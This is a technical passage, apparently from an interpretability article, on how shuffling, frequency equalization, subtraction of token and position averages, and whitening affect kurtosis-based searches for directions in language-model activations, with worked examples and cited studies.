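The main objection to shuffling is that it changes the text but not the network. A trained network still applies everything it has learned to the shuffled text, so the remaining kurtosis does not measure input statistics alone. Shuffled text is also unlike anything in training, and it may produce extreme activations that ordinary text never does.

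Suppose, for example, that a direction tracks sentence position, and its projection goes up by one with each token since the last full stop. If every sentence has 20 tokens, the projection takes 20 values equally often and its excess kurtosis is about −1.2. Shuffling places the full stops at random, leaving many short gaps between them and a few very long ones. This raises the excess kurtosis to about 6, although the network's computation hasn't changed.

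O'Connor and Andreas repeated many of their tests on a model that had never trained on altered text. Deleting certain kinds of words from the context made its predictions much worse, even though models trained on such text had lost little or nothing from the same deletions. The damage therefore came largely from unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

The best reply is to shuffle the text for an untrained network as well. This gives four measurements, with the network trained or untrained and the text ordered or shuffled. We then compare how much word order changes the kurtosis in each network:

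$$\Delta = (\kappa_{\text{trained, ordered}} - \kappa_{\text{trained, shuffled}}) - (\kappa_{\text{untrained, ordered}} - \kappa_{\text{untrained, shuffled}}).$$

The second bracket measures how much word order changes the kurtosis through the text and architecture alone. Subtracting it leaves the part of the effect that depends on training. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

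| Direction | Trained, ordered | Trained, shuffled | Untrained, ordered | Untrained, shuffled | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "after" | 8.2 | 8.2 | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| The phrase "as soon as" | 24 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| First token of the text | 1,019 | 1,019 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "after" when it refers to time | 4.5 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −3.7 |

The "after" direction scores zero because both networks produce it even when the tokens are shuffled. The phrase detector scores 17 because shuffling reduces its kurtosis much more in the trained network than in the untrained one. The first-token direction also scores zero, even though training created it, so a score of zero rules out only a learned dependence on word order.

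The last row is the hardest to interpret. In scrambled text, the network might default to the more common meaning and respond to every "after", which would double the word's effective frequency and raise the excess kurtosis from 4.5 to 8.2. In that case, the negative score comes from something the network learned about context. But an abnormal response to scrambled text could produce the same score, so a negative Δ requires checking which tokens are responsible. A positive Δ can also mislead if the unusual input happens to suppress a direction.

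Each network still needs its own search for directions. A search on ordered text favours directions that happen to look extreme in that sample, so it is better to find the directions on one set of documents and compare ordered with shuffled text on another.

Differences and ratios can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose shuffling reduces the kurtosis from 40 to 20 in the trained network and from 10 to 2 in the untrained one. The drop is 12 larger in the trained network (Δ = 12), which suggests a learned effect, but shuffling removes only 50% of the kurtosis there, compared with 80% in the untrained network. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

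No published study appears to have run all four measurements with kurtosis. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, came close, but they measured the effective number of dimensions over which activations spread. In three trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, activations tended to spread over more dimensions on ordered Wikipedia text than on shuffled text. Haim and McNamee also tested untrained models, which behaved differently, but only on short, ordered text, so they can't tell how much of the effect of word order comes from the architecture. Cheng and colleagues can't tell either, because they measured Pythia at different stages of training but only on ordered text.

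Training a second network on shuffled text would answer the objection more directly, because shuffled input would then be familiar to the network. This takes a lot of compute, but Sinha and colleagues have already released RoBERTa models trained on normal text and others trained on shuffled text. Fitting ICA to each model's activations on the kind of text it was trained on would show how much non-Gaussianity a network develops when it can learn which words occur together but very little about their order.

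## What does equalizing token frequencies remove?

Shuffling a text doesn't change how often each word occurs. Since frequency has a large effect on excess kurtosis, a researcher may also want to know what a direction's kurtosis would be if every word were equally frequent. Equalizing token frequencies changes only how much each occurrence counts in the measurement. The network still processes ordinary text, not the unfamiliar input that makes shuffling hard to interpret.

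### Three procedures

Equal sampling takes the same number of occurrences of every token type, for example three, and computes the kurtosis from those alone.

Inverse-frequency weighting keeps all the occurrences but counts each one less if its type is common. If a type appears $n_t$ times, each of its occurrences gets the weight $w_i = 1/n_t$, which gives every type a total weight of 1. The kurtosis becomes

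$$\kappa_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i (z_i-\bar z_w)^4 \,/ \sum_i w_i}{\left(\sum_i w_i (z_i-\bar z_w)^2 \,/ \sum_i w_i\right)^2} - 3,$$

where $\bar z_w$ is the weighted mean.

Equal sampling and weighting both measure how non-Gaussian the projection would be if every type were equally common, which is not the case in any real text. When Yokoi drew words from a vocabulary with equal probability, the sample included "scintillation", "rubato" and "hexahedron". A sample drawn by real frequency contained "the" several times.

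Frequency matching leaves the frequencies unchanged and tests whether a token, or a group of tokens, stands out from others that are equally common. For example, "after" would be compared with other words that each make up about 0.1% of the text.

### The "after" direction at equal frequencies

Weighting all tokens equally, as the embedding-only baseline does with one row per vocabulary entry, reduces the share of "after" to 1 in 50,257. Excess kurtosis along the "after" direction falls from 8.2 to 0.2. But the activations haven't changed, so the direction still separates "after" from every other token as well as before.

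Equalizing token frequencies can also raise the kurtosis. For a noise-free indicator of a word with 5% frequency, slightly less than that of "the", it rises from 15 to about 50,000. With noise, it rises only if the word's offset exceeds about 29 noise standard deviations for a 5% word, or about 84 for a 0.1% word.

The result also depends on which types the researcher includes. Many studies would leave out types that occur too rarely to measure reliably. The table applies the Zipf law from Davis and Drusvyatskiy's training run to a sample of a million tokens.

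| Weighting | Types included | "after", offset 10 | 5% word, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 50,257 | 8.2 | 15 |
| Equal, all types | 50,257 | 0.2 | about 50,000 |
| Equal, types seen at least 10 times | about 14,700 | 0.7 | about 14,700 |
| Equal, types seen at least 100 times | about 1,000 | 8.1 | about 1,000 |

With the strictest cutoff, the kurtosis for "after" returns almost exactly to its original value, because each of the 1,000 remaining types makes up 0.1% of the data. Equal-weight kurtosis depends on vocabulary size for the same reason. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 256,000 vocabulary entries, the same direction would have an equal-weight kurtosis of 0.04, so these values aren't comparable between models with different vocabularies.

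Splitting the data by frequency doesn't avoid the problem. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) divides token types into common, medium and rare groups that each cover a third of all occurrences, then measures the covariance of the activations within each group. If we measured kurtosis within these groups instead, "after" would fall in the common group and make up 0.3% of it. Its excess kurtosis there would be about 17, twice the original value.

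Equal weighting can reduce one real confound, the difference in spread between common and rare tokens. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that in lower layers common tokens lie near the center of the activations and rare ones at the edge, and that this effect fades in upper layers. Suppose the rarest types, which cover a third of the text, spread twice as widely as the rest. Typical directions then have an excess kurtosis of 1.5. Under the same Zipf law, these types make up 89% of the vocabulary, so equal weighting gives nearly all the weight to types with the same spread, and the excess kurtosis falls to 0.2.

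All these figures are for fixed directions. If a researcher finds the directions on ordinary text and equalizes afterwards, frequency has already influenced which directions get tested. In GPT-2 Small, for example, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* finds that 66.5% of single-token features respond to words ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, about 2.5 times the baseline share. Repeating the search on weighted data can make it nearly arbitrary which words get a direction. In a random embedding table, all 50,257 token directions would have an excess kurtosis near 11, and ICA can return at most 768 of them.

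### Frequency and extreme coordinates

There is good evidence that word frequency affects extreme values in trained networks, although this evidence concerns individual coordinates, not excess kurtosis across tokens. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied coordinates of BERT and RoBERTa with unusually large normalization parameters in every layer. Disabling the two such coordinates in BERT lowered its accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random coordinates had no effect.

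When BERT processed Wikipedia text, the size of these two coordinates at each token correlated with the token's frequency in the training data much more strongly than the size of random coordinates did. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers for one coordinate and near the input for the other.

To test whether frequency causes the outliers, they trained three smaller BERT models from the same initial weights on differently prepared text.

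| Training text | MNLI accuracy | Without the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| One separator per 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separators after sentences, many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Flattening the frequencies almost eliminated the damage, which supports a causal role for token frequency. But the replacements also turned much of the text into nonsense, and the resulting model was worse overall. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the effect. The middle row is also hard to explain by frequency alone, because using about a tenth as many separators produced a more damaging outlier. The researchers suggest that this model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one.

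### A frequency effect can be learned

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, identified a function that such coordinates serve. They took the first 100 words of each of 50,000 Wikipedia fragments and had eight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, predict the next token. They called a last-layer coordinate an outlier if its median size was within the top 1% of all values in that layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers.

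In five of the eight models, these coordinates push the prediction towards common words. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points, while zeroing equally many random coordinates lowered it by at most 0.1. Without its 36 outliers, Pythia-12B predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. With only those 36 coordinates, it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments and was still right 4.7% of the time. The push towards common words is nearly constant, and the other coordinates outweigh it when the context favors a rarer word.

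The mechanism develops during training. At step 500, Pythia-12B already favored words such as "the" and "and" but had only one outlier coordinate. By step 4,000 it had 38, and by step 64,000 removing the outliers lowered performance by more than 5 points. The other three models behaved differently. Removing the outliers barely affected OPT-13B and Gemma 9B, and StableLM 12B dropped 19 points but then predicted fewer distinct tokens.

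Some models also use frequency to regulate their confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies six MLP units in Pythia 410M that are tied to token frequency. Four became more active when a random sequence repeated, and suppressing three of those four made the model's predictions significantly less certain.

Token frequency is an input statistic, but a network can also learn to represent and use it, so a researcher who discards every direction related to frequency may discard a learned feature. Equal weighting doesn't reliably remove such features either. For example, if a direction's projection is the logarithm of the current token's frequency, its excess kurtosis under the Zipf law is about −0.8 on ordinary text, so a search for high kurtosis would miss it. Weighting all token types equally raises the excess kurtosis to about 6, because most types are rare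 and the few common ones become the extreme values.

It also matters which frequency the researcher equalizes. Puccetti and colleagues compared activations with the frequency of the token that BERT was reading, whereas Macocco and colleagues focused on the token being predicted. Removing outliers made BERT predict more common words, the opposite of what Macocco and colleagues found in their models. They suggest that the different architectures and definitions of an outlier may explain this.

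In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) compressed the last activation of GPT-2 Small to eight numbers and found that 34% of predictions survived, with rarer tokens tending to need more dimensions. The compression might have favored common tokens because they dominated the data used to fit it, so Quemy weighted each activation by the inverse frequency of its next token and refitted everything. The share of surviving predictions fell only to 31%, and the correlation between token rarity and the number of dimensions needed fell from 0.49 to 0.43. This is a good template for a kurtosis study because it repeats the whole analysis, including the fit, under the new weights.

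### Rare tokens and large weights

Equalizing token frequencies requires enough occurrences of every type, but most types have few. Under Zipf's law, the rarest entry in GPT-2's vocabulary should appear three or four times in a million tokens. Sampling three occurrences of each type would discard 997 of the 1,000 occurrences of "after". If a direction responds to "after" only when it refers to time, and half of the occurrences do, then one in eight of these three-occurrence samples would contain no use that the direction responds to.

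Weighting keeps the common words' occurrences but makes the result sensitive to the rare ones. Survey statisticians face the same problem when a few respondents stand in for a large group. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, gives the usual measure of what this costs, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

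For a million tokens weighted by inverse frequency, the effective sample size is about 330,000 if type frequencies follow Zipf's law. The formula for this size applies to the accuracy of a mean and assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being measured. Kurtosis, however, depends on the most extreme values, which may come from rare tokens. For example, if a type appears only once and its projection is 30 noise standard deviations, that occurrence adds 0.8 to the ordinary excess kurtosis but about 16 to the weighted one.

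Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the derivation of the effective sample size formula in importance sampling, a related weighting method, rests on too many assumptions for the formula to be even a reasonable approximation. A safer check is to repeat the kurtosis calculation on different sets of documents. Capping the largest weights also helps, but it only partly equalizes the frequencies.

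### Comparing tokens of the same frequency

Matching avoids extreme weights and is best suited to testing whether a group of tokens belongs together. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used it on Pythia-160M's output matrix, which has one vector for each vocabulary entry, used to score that entry as the next token. They trained classifiers to recognize 35 word categories, such as animal nouns, from these vectors. For comparison, they replaced each category with random tokens matched on frequency, number of characters, vector length, spacing and capitalization.

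At initialization, the real categories scored about the same as the random sets. By the end of training, their median accuracy was 27 percentage points above the cutoff for the top 5% of control scores. The matching had not accounted for variants of one word in the real categories, such as "dog" and "Dog", which can be split between the training and test data. Keeping variants together lowered the median accuracy from 87.4% to 84.1%, and one category fell to chance.

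The same design would work for kurtosis. In a random table with 768 coordinates, any three unrelated words that each make up 0.1% of the text each have an offset of 16 along the average of their vectors, and the excess kurtosis in that direction is about 62. If training had given all three words the same vector, the excess kurtosis would be about 159. A direction for "after", "before" and "when" therefore needs higher kurtosis than random groups of equally common words, not just higher kurtosis than a Gaussian. Matching by frequency is much less useful for a single word, because an untrained network also gives every other word of that frequency its own direction.

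Closer matching leaves fewer pairs to compare. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) matches SAE features by how often they are active. Requiring matched features to be within 5 percentile points of each other kept 55% of the pairs. Allowing 20 points kept 86%, but the remaining difference in activity was about five times as large. The paper notes that its matched features may still differ in grammar, position or meaning.

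None of these procedures equalizes the frequency of word pairs, although SAEs in later layers often memorize common pairs, as Dooms and Wilhelm found. Pair frequency in the training data may matter too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that two language models represent a factual relation along a consistent direction only if its subject and object appear together often enough. When every type has equal weight, the share of the data on which a direction is active is

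$$p' = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t P(\text{active}\mid t),$$

where $V$ is the number of types and $P(\text{active}\mid t)$ is the fraction of a type's occurrences that activate the direction. A detector for "as soon as" that is active at "soon" therefore still depends on how often "soon" appears in that phrase.

Equalizing token frequencies also leaves topics in place, though it changes their kurtosis. Suppose a medical topic covers 1% of the text with an offset of 10, and 5% of token types appear only in medical articles. Weighting token types equally raises the topic's share to about 6% and lowers its excess kurtosis from 23.5 to about 8.5. Matching words by frequency doesn't remove topics either, because two words with the same frequency can be spread very differently across documents. "After" appears in most articles, while a drug name may have all its 1,000 occurrences in a handful of them, so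 any difference between the two words may partly reflect the drug name's topic.

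## What does subtracting token and position averages remove?

Residualizing changes the activations, unlike equalizing token frequencies. For each token occurrence, we subtract the part of the activation that we can predict from the token's identity and position, then check whether the remainder is still non-Gaussian.

### How the subtraction works

The usual model is a sum of averages. For occurrence $i$, of token type $t$ at position $p$, the activation is

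$$h_i = \mu + \tau_t + \pi_p + r_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_t$ is the token type's typical departure from it, $\pi_p$ is the position's, and $r_i$ is the residual. We choose $\mu$, $\tau_t$ and $\pi_p$ to minimize the residuals' total squared length. Simple averages would do this if every token type occurred equally often at every position. Real text is uneven, so we subtract the token averages, then the position averages of what is left, and repeat until nothing changes.

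We can subtract the averages before or after projecting onto a direction and get the same result, so testing one direction takes only a single number per occurrence. To find out whether any non-Gaussian directions remain, we have to subtract the averages from the full vectors and run ICA again on the residuals.

In the "after" direction, where the noise has the same distribution for every token, subtracting the averages leaves only Gaussian noise, so the excess kurtosis falls from 8.2 to zero. The excess kurtosis of 188 from a random embedding table also falls to zero, as does that of a direction whose offset rose from 3 to 10 through training. Subtracting the averages removes a consistent response to one word whether or not the network learned it. At the embedding layer, it removes everything, so the residuals are all zero and their kurtosis is undefined.

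*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) used an earlier version of this decomposition, splitting activations into an overall average, an average for each position, an average for each text sequence, and a residual. On web text, the position averages had a relative size of 0.84 in GPT-2 but only 0.14 in Llama 2. These figures compare the largest singular value of each part and are averaged over layers. The sequence averages clustered by document and topic. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) makes a similar split for image models.

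Song and Zhong's version has no token term, so it would leave the "after" direction at about 8.2. But it would remove a topic that shifts every token in a document, which token averages mostly leave in place. A kurtosis study could subtract token, position and document averages.

### Sums, pairs and regressions

The sum of token and position averages is one of several possible models. For GPT-2, which has 1,024 positions, these models differ greatly in the number of values to estimate.

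| What we subtract | Vectors to estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token averages plus position averages | 51,281 | Misses effects of a particular token at a particular position |
| A separate average for every token-position pair | 51,463,168 | Most pairs have too few occurrences |
| A linear regression on the token's embedding | 769 | Misses token effects that are not linear in the embedding |

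A million tokens are too few to estimate a separate average for every pair of token and position. In a sample that size, "after" appears about 1,000 times across 1,024 positions, or about once per pair. If a pair occurs only once, its average equals that one activation, so subtracting it leaves a residual of zero. Grouping positions into a few bands, with the first position in its own band, is more practical.

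When there are few combinations, averaging each one separately works well and shows how much a sum of averages misses. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences with six possible tokens, each sequence generated by one of three hidden tasks. They computed an average for each of the 18 combinations of task and current token, then measured how much of the variation between these averages a sum of task and token averages could not explain. When the tasks were random dice, the unexplained share never exceeded 1.3%. When each token depended on the previous one, it rose from under 0.1% in the first layer to 51% in the last. The experiment used tasks rather than positions, but it shows that a sum of averages can fit the first layer almost perfectly and miss about half of this variation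 in the last.

A linear regression on the embedding fits one matrix for all tokens, so rare tokens need no averages of their own. The regression removes the "after" offset only if the layer's response to "after" is a linear function of its embedding, and an MLP's response usually isn't. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a more flexible function can leave a smaller residual when predicting each layer's update from the token's current activation.

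Subtracting the embedding itself is even simpler because it requires no fitting, but it can backfire. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) did this in GPT-2 Medium to separate a token's identity from its context. The remainder pointed partly against the embedding, with a cosine of about −0.35. At layer 1, the embeddings had a length of about 3.1 and the remainders about 6.3, so the remainder has a component of about −2.2 along the embedding, compared with about +0.9 for the full activation. Subtracting the embedding would then more than double the size of this component. Part of it may be an average shared by all tokens, which would not affect kurtosis.

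*The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) instead removes the component of each activation along its token's embedding. This avoids the overshoot, but information about the token can remain in other directions.

### Differences in spread

Subtracting averages does not remove differences in spread. Suppose half of the residuals have variance 1 and the other half have variance 9, because activations vary more with context for some tokens than for others. The average variance is 5 and the average squared variance is 41, so by the scale-mixture formula the excess kurtosis is 3 × 41/25 − 3, or 1.92. Better estimates of the averages would not change this value.

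We can standardize within each token by dividing each residual by the standard deviation of that token's residuals. This gives every token's residuals variance 1 and brings the excess kurtosis to zero. It is easy along one direction, but standardizing every direction before a new search would require a 768 × 768 covariance matrix for each token type, and few types occur often enough to estimate one. Dividing by the typical length of each token's residuals is more practical, but it equalizes only the overall spread.

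Massive activations at the first token cause a similar problem. Suppose the first token of each 1,024-token text lies 1,000 noise standard deviations from the rest, and this offset varies by 1% between texts. Subtracting the position average lowers the excess kurtosis from about 1,019 to 24. It doesn't reach zero because the first token's residuals still have a standard deviation about 10 times that of the noise.

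Some massive activations are not at the first token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured how much of the total variance lies along the direction of greatest variance. Excluding the first position cut this share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it remained at 99.7%. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that texts in Qwen3 8B sometimes have a second token with an enormous activation. In one text collection this token is usually a digit, and in another it is the first content token after a short opening token. Subtracting token and position averages doesn't remove the activation, because the token's position varies and most digits don't have such an activation. If one in ten documents of 1,024 tokens had such a token, these tokens could produce an excess kurtosis of around 10,000.

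### Word pairs and topics

A direction that depends on context can keep some of its kurtosis after the subtraction, but how much depends on how often a word activates it. Suppose a direction responds to one word in certain contexts, with an offset of 10, and is active on 0.1% of all tokens. Its excess kurtosis is 8.2 before the subtraction.

| Share of the word's occurrences that activate the direction | Excess kurtosis after subtracting token averages |
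|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 7.9 |

A detector for a phrase that ends in a common word keeps most of its kurtosis, because the phrase hardly affects the word's average. The direction that responds to "after" only when the word refers to time loses much more. If half of the occurrences refer to time, the average for "after" is 5, and subtracting it moves the two clusters from 10 and 0 to 5 and −5. The excess kurtosis falls from 4.5 to 0.6, although the direction still separates the two uses. Standardizing within tokens lowers it to almost zero. Before dismissing such a direction, a researcher should check whether the residuals for a single word form two clusters.

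A topic's offset survives the subtraction if the topic's words also appear in other text. Suppose a medical topic covers 1% of the text with an offset of 10, and a fifth of its tokens are words found only in medical articles, such as drug names. Subtracting token averages removes the offset from those words, but the other four-fifths of the tokens keep it, and the excess kurtosis stays at 23.5.

The subtraction can also raise the kurtosis of a contextual direction, because it removes background variance that made the distribution look more Gaussian. An increase is therefore not necessarily an error. Suppose the same topic has an offset of only 3 and an excess kurtosis of 0.6, and token identity accounts for 90% of the background variance. If the token component looks Gaussian, removing it shrinks the background's standard deviation to about a third of its former value and raises the excess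 kurtosis to about 21.

*Priors in Time* (2025) provides a way to measure how much contextual structure is left after subtracting these averages. It projects each activation onto the space spanned by the preceding activations in the text and computes the share of variance the projection captures. The method would need a baseline if applied to the residuals, because 100 unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions would capture about 13% of the variance by chance.

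### The rare-token trap

Estimating the averages can create non-Gaussianity. If a token type appears once, its average equals that activation and the residual is zero. If it appears $m$ times, each activation makes up $1/m$ of the average subtracted from it, which multiplies the residual variance by $1 - 1/m$. Common tokens keep nearly all their variance while rare ones lose much of it, so the residuals form a scale mixture even if the original noise was Gaussian.

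The size of the effect depends on the sample. Under the Zipf law from Davis and Drusvyatskiy's training run, subtracting token averages from pure Gaussian noise produces an excess kurtosis of only about 0.02 in a million tokens. In 10,000 tokens it produces about 2.8, because roughly 45% of occurrences belong to a type that appears only once. Real documents repeat their own words, so their excess kurtosis is probably lower, but a small sample could still make noise look like a discovery. Standardizing within tokens also introduces an artifact, because the two standardized residuals of a type that appears twice are always 1 and −1.

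There are three common remedies, and each has a cost.

- **Held-out averages.** We estimate the averages on one set of documents and subtract them in another, so no occurrence contributes to its own average. The error in each average now adds variance instead of removing it, giving a factor of $1 + 1/m$. Rare tokens are then too spread out, which is also a scale mixture, and types missing from the first set have no average.
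- **Shrinkage.** We multiply each token's estimated effect by $m/(m+k)$, where $k$ is a constant. With $k = 10$, this removes 99% of the effect for a word seen 1,000 times but only 9% for one seen once. Most of a rare token's offset therefore stays in the data.
- **A minimum count.** We analyse only types that appear often enough. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026), which measures how activations vary within and between token types, requires 50 occurrences. The factor $1 - 1/m$ is then at least 0.98, and the artificial kurtosis is below 0.001. But the result no longer covers rare words.

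Held-out averages with a minimum count are probably the best default. They also guard against averages that reflect one set of documents instead of the token. Balogh measured how much worse predictions got when a linear map replaced an MLP, and averaged this for each token type. Among 221 types that appeared at least ten times and seemed to depend most on the MLP, these averages had a correlation of only 0.04 with averages from other Wikipedia articles. This quantity is much noisier than an activation, and selecting the most extreme types lowers the correlation further. The result is therefore a reason to be careful with small samples, but it doesn't show how badly activation averages transfer.

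### How much does token identity explain?

Adler and colleagues measured how much of the variance in activations token identity explains. They used two million tokens of web text and the 1,000 most frequent types, which cover about two-thirds of it. Their measure is

$$\eta^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance within token types}}{\text{total variance}}.$$

In GPT-2, subtracting token and position averages removed about 90% of the variance at the input and about 25% at layer 11. In Gemma 2 2B, it removed 85% at the first layer's output and about 15% in the deep layers. These figures weight every coordinate equally. Without equal weighting, the GPT-2 figure at the input is only 40%, because a few coordinates with very large variance dominate the total. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) rescales coordinates for the same reason before separating the effects of a word, its class and their interaction.

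Subtracting token averages removes most of the variance in early layers and much less in late ones, but kurtosis may not follow the same pattern. Along the "after" direction, token identity explains only 9% of the variance but all of the excess kurtosis, so a small $\eta^2$ in the late layers does not justify skipping the control.

Subtracting averages for the current token leaves much of the variance explained by the next token, so a direction that predicts a rare next word could remain. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* groups activations near the output by the next token in the text. In most of its models, that token's category explains 4% to 12% of the variance, and its identity within the category explains another 4% to 13%.

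### Subtracting what attention usually does

Token averages ignore which other words are present. Adler and colleagues offer a stricter null model, which predicts what each attention head would contribute if it treated every word in its usual way. When the current token has type $s$, the prediction is

$$\hat z = \frac{\sum_t n_t W_{st}\,\mu_t}{\sum_t n_t W_{st}}.$$

Here $n_t$ is how often type $t$ appears in the text so far, $W_{st}$ is the average attention from type $s$ to each occurrence of $t$, and $\mu_t$ is the average vector the head reads from $t$. The prediction depends on which words are present but not on their order.

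They measure how far a head departs from this prediction as one minus the cosine between its actual and predicted contributions. To test the measure, they gave GPT-2 passages of 128 tokens repeated twice. The departure rose at the start of the second copy, where the network can begin to copy from the first. Passages with larger increases also had larger improvements in next-token prediction.

We could measure the kurtosis of the difference $z - \hat z$ projected onto a direction. Subtracting $\hat z$ would remove the typical effect of each word and much of the topic, since the prediction already includes the effects of topical words, such as medical terms. Sensitivity to word order would remain. But the averages come from the trained network, so the null model tests whether a head is doing something specific to this text, not whether training shaped the head. Adler and colleagues measured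 angles between vectors and did not examine non-Gaussianity.

### Does this control remove too much?

Residualizing discards what the network has learned about a token along with the token's raw identity, which is the main objection to it. For example, the shared direction for "after", "before" and "when" has an excess kurtosis of about 159 if training has merged their vectors and 62 in a random table, but subtracting token averages reduces both to zero. It would also remove the directions in Qwen's embeddings that group "king" with "queen" and "father" with "mother".

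Subtracting position averages can cause similar damage. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tries to decode what language models compute while they process filler, such as a row of dots or a count. For each layer and position, it scores every vocabulary entry and subtracts its average score across examples. This can remove artifacts of the filler. But when the filler is a count, its digits are often intermediate results that the model needs, and the subtraction suppresses them too.

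The standard reply is that a direction is stronger evidence if it survives such a severe control than if it survives a mild one. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, make this argument about HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two networks trained on recorded speech. A classifier can recognize "cat" from these networks' activations, but perhaps only because the activations represent the sounds k, a and t. To test this, Huo and Dunbar estimated an average activation for each phoneme, or speech sound, with slight shrinkage. They subtracted the phoneme's average from the activation for each short slice of the recording, then trained a linear classifier to identify which of 8,217 words was being spoken.

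In the best layers, accuracy was a little over 90% before the subtraction, and removing phoneme averages left the overall pattern unchanged. Removing averages for sequences of three phonemes lowered accuracy considerably for many words, but it stayed well above the 50% achievable by guessing the most common word for each sequence. Huo and Dunbar conclude that the networks represent words as more than short sequences of sounds. They argue that if the subtraction had removed too much, this would only strengthen the conclusion.

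Subtracting a phoneme's average can also remove a whole word, because some words, such as "a", are a single phoneme. To limit this, the phoneme study left such words out when estimating the averages, which preserved information about them but left some phoneme information behind. A classifier could still identify the phoneme about 28% of the time in most middle layers, compared with 12% for always guessing the most common one. When the averages included those words, accuracy fell below 16% in most layers. A study of text tokens can't make this compromise, because a token is often a whole word, so its average includes whatever the network has learned about that word.

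Even the 28% probably understates how much information remained, because Huo and Dunbar first rescaled every coordinate to unit variance. In HuBERT's first transformer layer, the classifier identified the phoneme 48% of the time with this rescaling and 97% without it. Huo and Dunbar suggest that the activations for different phonemes have differently shaped distributions, which subtracting averages does not equalize. Rescaling a coordinate also rescales its averages, so the subtraction must have removed nearly the same information in both cases. It is more likely that the classifier learned less from the rescaled activations.

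High kurtosis in a direction after the subtraction is good evidence that the network learned something about context, provided two conditions hold. First, the subtraction must not have created the kurtosis, which requires averages computed on held-out data and enough occurrences of each token. Second, an untrained network must not produce similar residuals. It might, because its attention also mixes in topics and neighbouring words.

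Results obtained after subtraction don't show whether the directions it removes were learned. The direction for "after" may only mark that word, while the one for "after", "before" and "when" may reflect real learning, but subtraction reduces both to zero. A researcher can recover some of this information by analysing the token averages separately instead of discarding them. Weighting each average by its token's frequency and comparing the trained network with an untrained one would show whether training made the averages more non-Gaussian than a random table does.

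## Does whitening or length normalization remove any of it?

Researchers often whiten or length-normalize activations before searching for directions. Both steps only rescale activations, whereas residualizing subtracts part of each one. Whitening removes none of the confounds, because it cannot make the data any more or less Gaussian, but length normalization removes much of the non-Gaussianity that comes from differences in length.

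### Whitening leaves every kurtosis value in place

To whiten an activation $h$, we subtract the mean activation $\mu$ and multiply by a matrix $W$ that gives every direction variance one:

$$z = W(h-\mu).$$

If the activations vary in every direction, $W$ is invertible. More than one $W$ whitens the data, as *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) points out, but the proof works for any of them. The argument is then the same as for a random linear layer. The projection of the whitened data onto a direction $u$ is the projection of the original data onto $W^{\top}u$, minus a constant. Kurtosis does not depend on the constant or on the length of $W^{\top}u$, and because $W$ is invertible, every original direction is the direction of $W^{\top}u$ for some $u$. Whitening therefore leaves the set of kurtosis values and its maximum unchanged. Forré gives the matching identity for whole distributions,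 so whitening also preserves skew and separate clusters.

The "after" direction stays at 8.2, but its vector has different coordinates in the whitened space, so a researcher who reuses the old vector without converting it will measure another direction.

Whitening doesn't remove differences in length either. If 1% of the vectors are five times as long as the rest, typical directions have an excess kurtosis of about 11 before and after whitening. *Numerical considerations and a new implementation for ICS* (2022) describes the general case, in which whitening turns elliptical data into spherical data. A spherical distribution looks the same in every direction, but its vectors can still vary in length.

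*Projection pursuit based on Gaussian mixtures and evolutionary algorithms* (2019) warns that whitening may hide structure that was visible before. This is compatible with the proof, because the structure is still there in some direction but may be harder to find by searching.

### What whitening changes

Whitening changes which directions count as typical. Suppose the data has two independent coordinates, one Gaussian with variance 100 and the other with variance 1 and an excess kurtosis of 15. Before whitening, the diagonal direction, which mixes them equally, has variance 50.5, nearly all of it from the Gaussian coordinate. Its fourth cumulant is 15/4 = 3.75, so its excess kurtosis is 3.75/50.5², or about 0.0015. Whitening shrinks the Gaussian coordinate to variance 1, which raises the diagonal's excess kurtosis to 3.75.

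| | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Highest excess kurtosis in any direction | 15 | 15 |
| Excess kurtosis of the diagonal | 0.0015 | 3.75 |
| Share of directions with excess kurtosis above 1 | 11% | 66% |

Whitening can also lower the diagonal's value. It falls from 14.7 to 3.75 if the standard deviation is 10 for the non-Gaussian coordinate and 1 for the Gaussian one.

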